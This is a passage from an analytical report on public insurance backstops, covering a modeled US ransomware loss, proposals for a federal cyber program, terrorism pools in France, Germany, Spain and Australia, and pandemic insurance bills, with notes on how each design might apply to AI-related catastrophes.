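The Federal Insurance Office has also modeled a ransomware worm that exploits a newly discovered flaw in a widely used operating system. Such a worm copies itself from computer to computer, encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them. The office simulated the attack 10,000 times on a synthetic portfolio of 2 million policies, built from the data of 61 insurers with $4.17 billion in cyber premiums.

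The model estimated no losses at the once-in-50-years level, $3.3 billion at once in 100 years and $49.2 billion at once in 1,000 years. More than half of the loss was lost income, and about a fifth was ransom payments. The once-in-1,000-years loss is more than five times the $9.46 billion in premiums written in the US cyber insurance market in 2025. It may overstate what insurers would owe, because the model did not account for policy exclusions.

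Suppose the $49.2 billion attack happens. Nothing burns or breaks, and nobody finds out who was responsible.

If the same worm hit Britain, Pool Re would pay nothing. It reinsures only policies that cover at least fire or explosion, so a cyber-only policy wouldn't qualify. If a company's property policy included cyber cover, the hacking exclusion would apply because there was no physical event to restore cover. The Treasury also couldn't certify the attack without evidence linking the attackers to an organization that uses force or violence to influence a government. Even with that evidence, the exclusion would still apply.

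The US program would come closer to paying, because many of the policies are in covered lines and it can share losses of income even when nothing physical is damaged. The obstacle would be certification. The Treasury Secretary has to find that the attackers meant to coerce the population or the government, and a ransom demand suggests that they wanted money. The American Academy of Actuaries told the Treasury that the difficulty of tracing attackers would create "a great deal of uncertainty about the application of TRIA". The Act also requires damage in the United States and doesn't make clear whether encrypted files count as damage. The Federal Insurance Office's model avoids these questions by assuming that the Secretary certifies the attack.

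Two insurers that each have $100 million of cyber premium in covered lines illustrate how much certification matters. One sells only cyber insurance, while the other has $5 billion of premium across all the covered lines. If losses are proportional to cyber premium, each owes about $1.18 billion. The figures are in millions of dollars and leave out private reinsurance.

| | Cyber specialist | Large general insurer |
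|---|---|---|
| Loss on cyber policies | 1,180 | 1,180 |
| Insurer pays if the attack is not certified | 1,180 | 1,180 |
| If certified: deductible | 20 | 1,000 |
| If certified: 20% coinsurance | 232 | 36 |
| If certified: government pays | 928 | 144 |

Without certification, the specialist would owe almost twelve times its annual premium. Unless it had bought a lot of private reinsurance, it would probably fail and leave some customers unpaid. With certification, its share would fall to $252 million. Commercial policyholders, including businesses that had never bought cyber insurance, would later repay the Treasury through surcharges.

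### The case for a separate cyber program

Several groups want Congress to create a backstop that doesn't depend on the attacker's motive. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, told the Treasury that most cyber incidents probably can't qualify as terrorism. It proposed a program that would pay when total insured cyber losses passed a set amount, with a retention, coinsurance, a cap and recoupment. The ransomware attack could qualify whoever launched it, and a faulty software update might qualify too, where policies cover it.

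The foundation mainly argues that cyber insurers can't spread their risk. Three operating systems dominate desktop and laptop computers and three companies dominate cloud computing, so one flaw can produce claims from all of an insurer's customers. Reinsurers face the same problem. The foundation expects AI to make it worse, because models that quickly find and exploit flaws leave less time to fix them. It argues that a federal backstop would let insurers charge less.

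The foundation also points to how little cyber insurance pays. A White House estimate put the cost of malicious cyber activity to the US economy at $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016, while US insurance claims came to only about $3 billion in 2023. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since insurance may pay little because few companies buy it, and the foundation itself gives low demand as part of the reason. Cheaper policies would help only if price is what deters them.

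Others have reached similar conclusions. The insurer AEGIS told the Treasury in comments on the program that the terrorism act is poorly suited to broader cyber losses. BOMA, which represents building owners, also preferred a separate law. Its members rely on the terrorism program and have an interest in keeping cyber risk from complicating the program's renewal. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was more cautious, recommending in 2022 that the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency assess whether catastrophic attacks warrant a federal insurance response.

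The best-supported objection is that insurers don't seem short of capacity. Cyber insurers have been competing for customers, and US cyber prices fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row, according to *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026). The number of policies rose 33% in 2025, to 5.84 million. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents state regulators, told the Treasury that the cyber market doesn't have the broad availability problem that followed September 11.

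But a market can have plenty of capacity for ordinary claims and very little for a catastrophe. The broker Aon told the Treasury that large, systemic cyber events are "increasingly subject to exclusions or tight limitations". Low prices don't show that insurers have capacity for losses their policies exclude, though they do undercut the foundation's claim that a shortage of supply is keeping premiums high.

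Attacks by governments are a harder problem for the proposal. Many cyber policies exclude acts of war, and some exclude state-backed attacks, but there is no settled case law on what counts as cyber war. The foundation would limit its program to risks that insurers already cover, so it would presumably pay nothing where those exclusions applied. Yet a state attack on power grids or cloud providers could be the kind of catastrophe that people expect a backstop to cover. If the program covered such attacks, taxpayers would take on a risk that the foundation says insurers can't price.

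Pool Re has proposed a separate British scheme for state-sponsored attacks. According to Insurance Insider's *Further details emerge on Pool Re cyber-cover plans*, it would use parametric triggers linked to financial losses and the number of companies affected. Both can be measured without knowing the attacker's purpose, but someone would still have to decide whether a state was behind the attack. A backstop for AI failures could use similar measures, since its administrators might know how many companies had lost service long before they knew why.

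The proposal could also make companies and insurers less careful. The foundation reports that insurers still rely mainly on what customers tell them about their own security, and that insurance hasn't improved security as much as policymakers hoped. An insurer that could pass 80% of its largest losses to the government would have less reason to start checking customers' security. Retentions and coinsurance would preserve some of the incentive to check, though a deductible based on premium may leave a small insurer with little of the loss, as the specialist in the table shows. Congress could require insurers to verify basic security measures before their losses qualified. Neither approach would do much about a flaw in the operating system, which only its maker can fix.

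### Prices after the fall 2026 attacks

The rise in AI-assisted attacks in the fall of 2026 is an early test of the private insurance market. Clients of the broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, and a Marsh executive attributed a significant number to AI (Insurance Journal, *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows*, 2026). Japan's biggest property insurers saw a sharp jump in claims (Sano, *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers*, 2026). By the end of November, some firms that help victims recover were turning them away (Satter, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026). That can make claims larger because businesses stay closed longer while they wait for help.

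There is little sign so far that insurers have changed their prices, limits or exclusions in response. Insurance Journal's *Cyber Rates Are Down, Risks Are Up* (2026) reported that prices were still down in mid-October. In November the cyber insurer Coalition forecast that AI attacks could raise claims and premiums (Underhill, *Coalition*, 2026). The research firm GlobalData expects global cyber premiums to grow 10% in 2027, after 6.9% in 2026, because more attacks will lead businesses to buy more cover.

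Customers could still lose cover even if the terms don't change. *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask* (Sanjose, 2026) reports that attackers have changed how they break in faster than insurers have updated the questions on their renewal forms, which puts at risk cover that customers think they have.

After ransomware attacks surged from 2019, cyber insurers raised prices, restricted cover and demanded better security, and by 2022 the market had largely adapted without a federal cyber program. But the surge consisted of many separate attacks, and no single worm hit most customers at once. Cyber policies usually run for a year, so a business that renewed at a low price in September 2026 may not see a higher one until September 2027.

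## Terrorism and extraordinary-risk pools in France, Germany, Spain and Australia

Pool Re, the UK's pre-funded terrorism reinsurer, helps only customers who buy terrorism insurance, and most small British firms don't. France, Spain and Australia closed that gap by putting the cover into ordinary policies by law. Germany left the choice to customers and backed a specialist insurer for large companies.

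| | France: GAREAT (large risks) | Germany: Extremus | Spain: Consorcio | Australia: ARPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cover compulsory? | Yes, in every property policy | No | Yes, through a surcharge on ordinary policies | Yes, in commercial property policies once a minister declares an incident |
| Who pays first? | Insurers, up to €500 million | Extremus, then its reinsurers | The Consorcio | Insurers, up to A$200 million |
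| Where does the money come from? | Premiums, with any surplus returned to insurers | Customers' premiums | The surcharge | Insurers' premiums, which vary by postcode |
| State guarantee | Unlimited above €2.8 billion | Capped, until the end of 2029 | Unlimited | A$10 billion |
| Payments so far | €35 million, including reserves for open claims | €680,000 and one smaller claim | €4.58 billion for the 2024 Valencia floods alone | Nothing for terrorism |

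### France: compulsory cover and an unlimited guarantee

Since 1986, French law has barred insurers from excluding terrorism from property policies. Property insurance is optional, but customers who buy it cannot decline the terrorism cover. They can only accept a lower limit on it for a small discount.

When reinsurers withdrew after September 11, French insurers therefore had to carry the risk without reinsurance or stop insuring the property, while American insurers could exclude terrorism. The French insurers reached an agreement with the government on December 10, 2001, and their pool, GAREAT, opened on January 1, 2002. AMRAE (2019), an association of French corporate risk managers, calls it the first terrorism pool in the world set up after the attacks.

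Members of the French insurers' association must pass to GAREAT every property risk insured for more than €20 million. This rule stops them from keeping the safest buildings and passing on only the likely targets. About 95% of France's large risks are in the pool, according to the broker WTW's *The Terrorism Pool Index 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 13 countries' schemes. Insurers can choose where to reinsure smaller risks, and they pass only about 14% of them to GAREAT.

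If an attack caused €5 billion of damage to large buildings, GAREAT's members would pay the first €500 million. Private reinsurers and a catastrophe bond would pay the next €2.3 billion, and CCR, the state's reinsurance company, would pay the remaining €2.2 billion. If the damage were €20 billion, CCR would pay €17.2 billion. The €100 million bond covers part of the losses between €500 million and €700 million, according to Reinsurance News.

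GAREAT has no equivalent of Pool Re's £7.4 billion fund. It charges insurers a premium, spends less than half of it on reinsurance, pays any claims and its own costs, and returns the rest. Insurers may build up their own reserves but don't have to. This avoids leaving a large fund idle, but GAREAT depends heavily on reinsurers renewing their contracts. If they withdrew after a major attack, it would have no savings to replace the €2.2 billion layer they cover.

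GAREAT's losses since 2002 total €35.2 million. They include about €1.2 million for a villa in Corsica that explosives destroyed in October 2023. The attacks in Paris in 2015 and Nice in 2016 killed more than 200 people, but GAREAT covers property, not injuries. A separate public fund, financed by a charge on property policies, compensated the victims.

CCR has never had to pay under its terrorism guarantee. Terrorism accounted for 4.6% of its premiums in 2025 and natural disasters for 95.2%, according to Atlas Magazine's *Caisse Centrale de Réassurance (CCR)*. The company lost money on its underwriting in each of the eight years before 2025, so it has experience with large claims, but from floods and droughts rather than terrorism.

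Like Pool Re, the French scheme covers nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, but it excludes the decontamination of soil and rubble. After a radioactive attack, a building's owner could claim for the building but might have to pay to clean the ground under it.

### Germany: a voluntary insurer with a temporary guarantee

Seventeen insurers and reinsurers founded Extremus in September 2002, after German insurers excluded terrorism from their large policies. Extremus sells policies in its own name, whereas GAREAT and Pool Re reinsure policies that other companies sell.

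It serves only large customers. On January 1, 2026, the minimum combined property and business interruption cover rose from €25 million to €50 million for new business. Customers below the minimum buy terrorism cover from ordinary insurers.

Extremus's founders projected annual premiums of €500 million or more, but customers paid just over €100 million in 2003, which is still the record. In 2005 it insured 1,070 German companies, according to Insurance Journal (2005). Its chief executive, Jörg Stapf, told WTW that premiums have grown steadily since 2017.

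Extremus keeps part of each loss and reinsures another part, some of it with its own shareholders. The federal guarantee covers losses above that, up to a fixed limit. In 2005 the whole program could pay about $12 billion a year.

The guarantee also has an expiry date, which the government has typically postponed by two or three years at a time. In July 2005, days after suicide bombers attacked London's transport network, the finance ministry announced a two-year extension and said the bombings had shown how important the program was.

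In 2022 the ministry began a broader review that considered a state-owned reinsurer, compulsory terrorism insurance, and replacing insurance with state payments after an attack. It decided to keep Extremus and gave it a five-year guarantee from January 2025, longer than the usual extension. Stapf says the basic structure hasn't changed since 2002. Germany's is therefore another temporary backstop that has lasted, and the government doesn't seem to have won the kind of concessions at its expiry dates that Congress won from American insurers in 2005. The higher minimum is a modest exception, since it moves some customers back to the ordinary market.

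Extremus paid its first claim after an attack that turned out not to be terrorism. On April 11, 2017, three bombs exploded beside the team bus of the football club Borussia Dortmund on its way to a Champions League match. The organizers postponed the match by a day to search the stadium for more bombs. The bomber had bought options that would gain value if the club's share price fell.

Extremus insured the stadium against losses from terrorist threats and paid €680,000 for ticket refunds, catering, staff and transport. Stapf maintains that the policy rightly covered the loss, because the threat was real when the organizers made their decision. If Extremus had needed to establish the bomber's motive first, it would have paid later or not at all.

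Extremus has had few other claims. It paid a small one for a threat to a shopping mall in the same year. Customers also reported losses from the 2016 attack on a Berlin Christmas market and from an attack on Berlin's power supply, but these were smaller than their deductibles.

### Spain: a list of events and a public body that pays claimants

Spain's Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros is a public body nearly half a century older than the other schemes. It covers "extraordinary risks" listed in Spanish regulations. The natural risks include floods, earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, severe windstorms and falling meteorites. The violent risks include terrorism, riots, rebellion, and actions of the armed forces or police in peacetime.

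Customers pay for this cover through a compulsory surcharge on their ordinary policies, and insurers must insert a standard clause that explains it. Spain's insurance regulator sets the surcharge and the clause's wording by resolution, and last amended them in December 2025 (BOE, *Resolución de 30 de diciembre de 2025*, 2025). People without a policy pay no surcharge and cannot claim from the Consorcio.

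When an event on the list happens, customers can claim directly from the Consorcio, which assesses the damage and pays them. Unlike in France and Australia, private insurers don't bear a first layer of losses. The state guarantees the Consorcio's obligations without limit.

The Consorcio covers injuries to people as well as damage to property. After bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people on March 11, 2004, victims or families with accident insurance could claim from the Consorcio. A property pool like GAREAT would not have paid these claims.

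The storm that flooded the province of Valencia on October 29, 2024 caused the largest loss in the Consorcio's 71 years, according to its director general, Rodríguez-Ponga Salamanca. By August 24, 2026, the Consorcio had received 251,696 claims from the storm, closed 99.6% of them and paid €4.578 billion, according to La Moncloa (2026), the Spanish prime minister's office. That is about €18,000 per claim. More than 132,600 payments were for vehicles and more than 62,500 for homes.

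The Consorcio also paid quickly. *The 2024 Valencia Floods* (Villamayor Pozo, 2025) reports payments of more than €2.6 billion by March 2025 and more than €4 billion by November. By those figures, claimants had received over half of the current total within about five months and almost 90% within about a year. Villamayor Pozo runs the Consorcio's operations, so he is not a neutral source, but the government's later total is consistent with his figures.

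No terrorism program has had a comparable test. The Consorcio could handle a quarter of a million claims partly because floods give its staff regular practice. A body that covered only AI catastrophes would get little practice before its first large loss, so a government might do better to assign that coverage to a body that already handles disasters.

### Australia: cover that a minister switches on

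Australian insurers withdrew terrorism cover from commercial property after September 11. Parliament responded with the Terrorism Insurance Act 2003, which lets insurers keep their terrorism exclusions but cancels them if a minister declares that a terrorist incident has occurred. Insurers must then pay claims under the other terms of their policies, even to customers who never asked for terrorism cover.

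The law applies to commercial and industrial buildings, construction sites, some farms, and expensive residential or mixed-use buildings. It covers property damage, the resulting loss of income, and an owner's or occupier's liability to others. It includes chemical and biological attacks but excludes nuclear and radiological attacks and computer crime.

Insurers can buy reinsurance from the Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation (ARPC), a government body. Buying it is optional, but nearly all do because they will owe the claims either way. In the year to June 2025, 231 insurers paid the corporation A$413 million, according to ARPC (2025).

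ARPC sets its rates by postcode. An insurer pays it 16% of the premium for a property in a major city center, 5.3% in other large urban areas and 2.6% elsewhere. Population density is a crude measure of terrorism risk, but these rates put more of the cost on likely targets than the American surcharge, which is the same percentage for everyone.

After an attack, each insurer pays up to 5% of its relevant premiums, with a minimum of A$100,000 and a maximum of A$12.5 million. Together, insurers pay at most A$200 million per incident. ARPC then pays A$500 million from its own assets, followed by private reinsurers, the rest of ARPC's assets and finally the federal government. The table uses the approximate layers in ARPC (2026) and assumes that insurers reach their A$200 million maximum. Its figures are in billions of Australian dollars.

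| | A$3 billion loss | A$20 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' retentions | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| First part of ARPC's assets | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Private retrocession | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rest of ARPC's assets | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Government guarantee | 0 | 10.0 |
| Policyholders | 0 | 5.8 |

The last row comes from the "reduction percentage", which the minister must announce if he or she expects payments under the guarantee to exceed A$10 billion. Insurers then cut every claim by that percentage. In the A$20 billion example it would be 29%, so a business with a A$10 million claim would receive A$7.1 million. The American program makes a similar cut above its $100 billion cap.

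The minister has to rely on an estimate, because nobody knows the total loss in the first days. If the estimate is too high, businesses lose money they need to rebuild, and if it is too low, the government may have to pay more than it promised. ARPC has built models of bomb blasts in city centers and of drifting toxic plumes to help with the calculation. A government that wanted to reduce payouts on AI claims in the same way would need a model of which businesses depend on which AI systems.

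Australia, like Britain, charges for its guarantee. In June 2025 the responsible minister directed ARPC to pay A$55 million a year for the guarantee and A$35 million for the right to keep its capital, according to the Australian Treasury's *Review of the Terrorism and Cyclone Insurance Act 2003* (2025). The two fees equal more than a fifth of ARPC's terrorism premiums. The guarantee costs 0.55% of the amount guaranteed, while private reinsurers charged about 2.5% for their 2025 layer. Much of that difference is justified, because a much smaller attack would trigger payments from the private layer.

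ARPC's terrorism reserves are less secure than they appear in the table. Since 2022 ARPC has also run a cyclone pool, and the two pools' money isn't legally separate. The Australian Treasury says this makes more money available for claims, but it also means cyclone claims can draw on the terrorism reserves. In June 2025, after Cyclone Alfred, the terrorism pool had net assets of A$1.5 billion, while the cyclone pool's liabilities exceeded its assets by A$734 million. The cyclone pool has its own A$10 billion guarantee, which limits the danger.

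### Three declarations and no payments

Ministers have used the Australian law three times, first after a gunman took hostages in the Lindt Café in Sydney in December 2014. Twenty insurers received 92 claims totalling A$2.3 million, all within their retentions, so ARPC paid nothing.

The second declaration followed the Bondi Beach attack of December 14, 2025. The Treasurer declared the attack a terrorist incident within two days and set the reduction percentage at zero, according to ARPC's *Bondi Beach attack declared a terrorism incident* (2025). The third, on March 20, 2026, concerned an attempt to bomb a crowd in Perth on January 26, which caused no property damage or injuries, according to ARPC's *Under the Cover* (2026). As of August 2026, ARPC expected no losses from either incident.

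Certifying a small attack in the United States or Britain can hurt businesses that declined terrorism cover, whereas an Australian declaration helps businesses without cover by removing the terrorism exclusion from their policies. This probably makes small incidents easier to declare in Australia, but the record does not show how quickly ministers would act if they also had to announce a 29% cut to every claim.

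The Australian pool, like the American program, began as a temporary measure. Six reviews between 2006 and 2021 all recommended keeping it. In September 2025 the Treasury asked whether it should become permanent, and estimated that private reinsurers could supply about A$6.5 billion of terrorism cover, less than half of what the pool offers. It also noted that ARPC has bought private reinsurance since 2008, but that the market has not grown enough to replace the pool. The government had not released the findings of the 2025 review by August 2026.

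### Who has the cover when it is needed

Compulsory terrorism cover has worked where governments have tried it. Every French property policy includes this cover, which most small British firms lack. In Germany, Extremus's premiums were a fifth of the original projection, which suggests that large companies often decline the cover too. Price may explain part of the shortfall, because terrorism rates had risen sharply after 2001. Extremus's income also does not show how many smaller firms buy cover from other insurers.

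Compulsory cover makes owners of unlikely targets help pay to insure likely ones, especially where the price barely varies with risk, and it doesn't protect anyone who has no policy. It can also push insurers out of a market if they can't reinsure what the law requires them to cover. France avoided this by arranging the guarantee within four months of September 11.

In Australia, insurers may write any terrorism exclusions they like, and the law cancels them only when a minister declares an incident. A similar law for AI could leave the new American exclusions in place for everyday claims and cancel them after a declared AI catastrophe. Insurers would then have a strong reason to buy public reinsurance, and the government could charge for it in advance. But the law would have to define a catastrophe clearly, because a single declaration could create billions of dollars of claims under policies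 that insurers had priced without accounting for them.

### Where the state's promise stops

Austria is a small market whose terrorism pool has no state guarantee. Insurers formed the pool in 2002, and the government chose not to add a public layer because it did not want to discourage private efforts. The pool pays at most €200 million a year and €5 million per policy. Belgium's scheme includes a government layer of €400 million and pays at most €1.7 billion a year. The French and Spanish governments promise to pay whatever their schemes owe.

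An unlimited guarantee is more useful than a capped one to a business or its bank, which can count on the full amount of a claim. The state can't measure the risk it takes, but its losses have a practical limit. The French guarantee covers insured property and income lost because of damage to it, and one attack could destroy only a small part of that property. A faulty AI model could interrupt business across the whole economy without damaging any property, so an unlimited guarantee of lost income would expose a government to far larger losses.

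A cap leaves policyholders to bear any losses above it, often when they can least afford to, so governments may come under pressure to pay anyway. If they do, the main effect of the cap is that they charged no fee for covering those losses.

### A list of events or a test of intent

The four schemes decide in different ways whether an event qualifies. In Australia, a minister declares that it does. In France, an attack qualifies without an official declaration if it meets the criminal code's definition of terrorism, though the state must agree if losses exceed a certain level. Germany's Extremus applies the wording of its own policies, and Spain's Consorcio checks whether the event is on its list of covered events.

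Spain's list of covered events works best when motive is irrelevant. Surveyors in Valencia could confirm that water had entered a house without asking why the river rose. Terrorism is harder to establish because the regulations define it partly by the attackers' aim of destabilizing the political system or spreading fear. The list also includes riots and rebellion, which helps because political violence that fails one definition may meet another. Violence for profit, like the Dortmund bombing, could still lead to disputes over coverage.

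State-backed sabotage makes intent harder to prove. Stapf says such attacks are difficult to attribute conclusively and the perpetrators rarely admit to them. Australia widened its definition of terrorism in November 2025 to include state-sponsored attacks, which removes one legal obstacle, but it is still just as hard for investigators to prove who was responsible.

For AI, a list could include an event such as a widely used model failing for more than a set number of hours, whatever the cause, so nobody would have to establish a motive. But a list covers only what its drafters thought to include. Spain's included meteorites but not pandemics, so businesses that closed in 2020 had no claim on the Consorcio.

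## Pandemic insurance: losses beyond private capital and the proposals that followed

Businesses in most other countries fared little better than Spain's in 2020. Insurance for lost income is usually an option on a property policy and pays only after physical damage, such as a fire. Washington State officials reviewed the policies of 84 insurers and found that two covered pandemics as standard and 15 more sold limited extra cover, according to the OECD's *Responding to the COVID‑19 and pandemic protection gap in insurance*. Almost no one bought a specialist pandemic policy that went on sale in 2018.

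Unlike the terrorism programs, which restored cover that insurers had withdrawn, a pandemic program would have to create cover that had hardly existed, and for much larger losses.

### One month of closures against the industry's capital

In April 2020, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association estimated that pandemic closures were costing US firms with fewer than 500 employees between $393 billion and $668 billion a month. US home, auto and business insurers had a combined $800 billion or so to pay all future claims, according to Carrier Management (2020). If their policies had covered these losses in full, the money would have run out in one to two months.

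APCIA was fighting bills that would have made insurers pay for COVID-19 closures, so it had a reason to prefer high figures. It later estimated losses of $255 billion to $431 billion a month. *Pandemic Business Interruption Insurance* (2021), by the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a US research group, points out that even this range probably reflects the worst weeks. It also notes that only 30% to 40% of small businesses carry business interruption cover. If only those businesses are counted, the loss falls to between $76.5 billion and $172.4 billion a month, and the industry's $800 billion would last roughly five to ten months. Insurers would still have been insolvent within a year, with no money left for other claims, such as those from hurricanes and car crashes.

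The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, estimated that the world lost about $4.5 trillion of output in 2020. Insurers collected about $30 billion a year in premiums for business interruption cover, so matching the loss would have taken 150 years of premiums, according to Insurance Journal's *It Would Take P/C Insurers 150 Years to Pay COVID-19 Business Interruption* (2020). This comparison exaggerates the problem, because nobody would insure all of the world's output, but covering even a tenth of the loss would have taken 15 years of premiums.

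The OECD estimated that one month of strict confinement cost businesses in 28 countries $1.7 trillion in revenue. It applied a Canadian survey of each sector's revenue losses in April 2020 to the other countries' mix of industries. An insurer would owe less than the lost revenue, since a closed restaurant also stops buying food. For comparison, the 2011 earthquake in Japan, the costliest single disaster since at least 1970, caused $234 billion of losses.

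### Pooling across countries and across decades

Reinsurers can usually cover a disaster more cheaply than a local insurer because they hold risks from around the world, so premiums from Japan help pay for a hurricane in Florida. In spring 2020 businesses in nearly every country were losing income at once, so there was no unaffected region whose premiums could pay for the others. Investors also offered little help. They like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes don't move the stock market, but the pandemic hit markets too. Earlier experiments such as the World Bank's pandemic bonds had moved only a little of the risk to investors.

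David Sampson, APCIA's president, concluded that a risk is uninsurable "where the same thing happens everywhere at the same time" (*Insurers Group To Promote Pandemic Backstop Alternative to Congress*). That is too sweeping, because a pandemic also raises life and health claims in many countries at once, and the Geneva Association judged those insurable in *In the pandemic, insurers can absorb customer health and life claims* (2020). Executives at the insurers Chubb and Farmers and the broker Marsh also disagreed with Sampson's side of the industry and said that insurers could carry some of the risk.

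Pandemics are rare, so their losses could in principle be pooled over time. The OECD roughly estimated the premiums needed to cover half of one month's lost revenue, assuming that insurers would pay out about 65% of premiums in claims. For all 28 countries, the amount covered would be $850 billion. Premiums would be about $13 billion a year if such a loss occurred once a century, and about $37 billion a year if it occurred every 35 years. Those are large sums next to the $30 billion paid worldwide for business interruption cover, but businesses could conceivably afford them.

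But the pandemic might come in the second year, so an insurer would need the $850 billion from the start. At the 8% return that investors wanted in the first section's example, that capital would cost $68 billion a year, about five times as much as the once-a-century cover itself. A government can borrow after the event instead of holding the money in advance, and this is the best economic argument for a public layer.

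Insurers' losses also depended on government orders. Pandemic models existed before 2020, but they predicted illness and deaths, not how many weeks a governor would keep restaurants shut. Lost income was hard to trace to an order, since a hotel that could legally stay open might have been empty because few people were traveling. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation warns that insurers could end up paying for a general recession.

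An AI failure could raise the same problem. If regulators ordered companies to stop using a flawed model, the loss might depend mostly on how long the ban lasted, and insurers would have no say in that.

### How courts read the policies

US policyholders filed just under 2,500 lawsuits over COVID-19 losses, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers (mostly) successful on COVID-19 business interruption lawsuits*. Most depended on the meaning of the phrase "direct physical loss or damage". Restaurants argued that they had lost the use of their dining rooms, and insurers replied that the rooms were physically unchanged. Many policies also had a virus exclusion, which insurers had developed more than 15 years earlier.

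Insurers won most of the cases. Courts almost uniformly required some physical damage, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend's *COVID All-Risk Policies*. *COVID-19 Map* (Zigterman, 2022) reported that by May 2022 judges had dismissed 515 of 1,376 federal suits and decided another 130 for insurers. About a third were not yet fully decided.

The highest courts of two states sided with policyholders. Vermont's ruled in 2022 that such losses might be covered. In December 2024, North Carolina's ruled for a group of restaurants whose insurer had neither defined "direct physical loss" nor excluded viruses. Justice Anita Earls wrote that the court resolves ambiguity in the policyholder's favor, according to ABC News' *North Carolina justices rule for restaurants in COVID-19 claims*. The same court ruled against a clothing chain whose policy excluded viral contamination.

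Robinson Cole's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Cases Reach the End of the Road* (2025) predicted that the North Carolina ruling would have little effect on the industry, but it still matters to individual businesses. In September 2026, more than six years after the lockdowns, a federal judge relied on the ruling in finding for four Durham businesses, according to Mealey's *Judge Rules For Durham, N.C. Restaurants As To Liability* (2026).

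British policyholders did much better, mainly because their policies were worded differently. Many small firms had extensions that covered lost income without physical damage, for instance if a notifiable disease broke out within a set distance of the premises. Insurers still rejected most early claims. In 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers' conduct, asked the courts to interpret a sample of 21 policy wordings. The Supreme Court gave the final judgment in January 2021, finding that many of the wordings did provide cover.

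The courts also limited insurers' use of "trends clauses", which adjust a claim for what the business would have earned anyway. Suppose a pub normally took in £10,000 a week. An insurer might argue that, even without the local outbreak, the pandemic elsewhere would have cut this to £2,000, so the insurer owed only £2,000 a week. The courts held that insurers generally could not reduce claims in this way.

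The test case took months instead of years and settled many disputes at once. In a similar Australian case, an appeal court ruled in November 2020 that some insurers' exclusions didn't work because of a drafting mistake. They referred to diseases listed under the Quarantine Act 1908, which Parliament had replaced in 2015.

In 2020, legislators in eleven US states and Puerto Rico introduced bills to make insurers pay some or all COVID-19 losses, in some cases despite explicit exclusions. None had passed by June 2021. The US Constitution restricts state laws that interfere with existing contracts, and regulators warned that the payments could bankrupt insurers. By November 2020, US insurers had received about 210,000 claims and paid $420 million, less than 0.2% of the lower estimate of one month's losses.

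AI losses could lead to similar disputes. Much of the cover for them is silent, so after a disaster courts would have to interpret clauses that nobody wrote with AI in mind. Policyholders might win more often than they did over COVID-19 if the AI failure caused physical damage or their policies didn't require any.

### A terrorism program for pandemics

The first serious proposal in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act of 2020* (2020), copied the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat, introduced it that May. Its statement of purpose repeats the older law's language about a "transitional period" for private markets, and it would have expired on December 31, 2027, the same day as the terrorism program.

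Under the bill, the federal government would have paid 95% of an insurer's losses above its deductible, compared with 80% for terrorism. The deductible would have been 5% of the insurer's commercial premiums from the previous year. Payments would have begun once insured losses across the industry passed $250 million, and stopped when they reached $750 billion in a year. As with the terrorism trigger, crossing the $250 million threshold would also have made the losses below it eligible. The bill contained no recoupment surcharge, so taxpayers would have borne the federal share permanently.

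Suppose an insurer with $10 billion of commercial premium owed $20 billion in one year for closures. It would pay a $500 million deductible and 5% of the other $19.5 billion, about $1.5 billion in total. If the same claims were spread over two calendar years, it would pay the deductible twice and owe about $2 billion. Either way, the government would pay at least 90% of the claims.

Insurers could choose each year whether to join, but those that did had to offer pandemic cover in all their business interruption policies, on much the same terms as their cover for other events. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation thought few insurers would volunteer, because nobody could say how long a pandemic would last or how many would occur. It also doubted that insurers had enough adjusters. Insurers normally expect to examine claims from a few burned or flooded businesses at a time, but the bill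 required them to process every closed business's claim individually.

Maloney's *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act of 2021* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021) changed the design substantially. Every commercial insurer would have to take part, and the government would pay 95% of losses, with no deductible, cap or recoupment. Insurers would also have to offer cover that paid a set portion of 180 days' payroll and fixed costs. A business would receive this payment automatically if the government had certified a health emergency and the state or city had ordered that type of business to close.

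The federal cover would be free to insurers for about five years, and the free period would restart after a certified emergency affecting at least 40% of the population. Once the free period ended, the Treasury could set a price intended to recover the program's cost over no less than five years. The second version gave private insurers a smaller share of losses and the government a larger one than the first had. In terrorism insurance, the private share grew and the government's shrank, because insurers urgently needed that program. Insurers were reluctant to join the pandemic program at all, and Maloney had little to bargain with.

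### What insurers offered instead

APCIA and two other trade groups proposed a Business Continuity Protection Program, which would let businesses buy up to three months of payments from the Treasury through insurance agents. The payments would cover as much as 80% of payroll and operating expenses. Insurers could handle administration, but the government, not insurers, would bear the basic program's losses.

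Payments would go out on the first, 30th and 60th days after the president declared a viral emergency at a governor's request, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Pandemic Response Revenue Replacement Mechanisms*, which compares five plans. Businesses would not have to prove a loss, but the program could audit them afterward. The Committee estimates that the program could have cost between $612 billion and $1.04 trillion if every small business had joined.

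The groups sensibly proposed that businesses be required to buy the cover at least 90 days before the emergency, to discourage them from waiting for news of an outbreak. President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on March 13, 2020, so the deadline would have been December 14, 2019, more than two weeks before China reported the outbreak in Wuhan.

Chubb, one of the largest US commercial insurers, thought the industry should carry some pandemic risk, but McLaughlin (2020) told a House hearing on its behalf that pandemics were "broadly uninsurable" without the government's help. Chubb's *Pandemic Business Interruption Program* (2020) had separate parts for small and large businesses.

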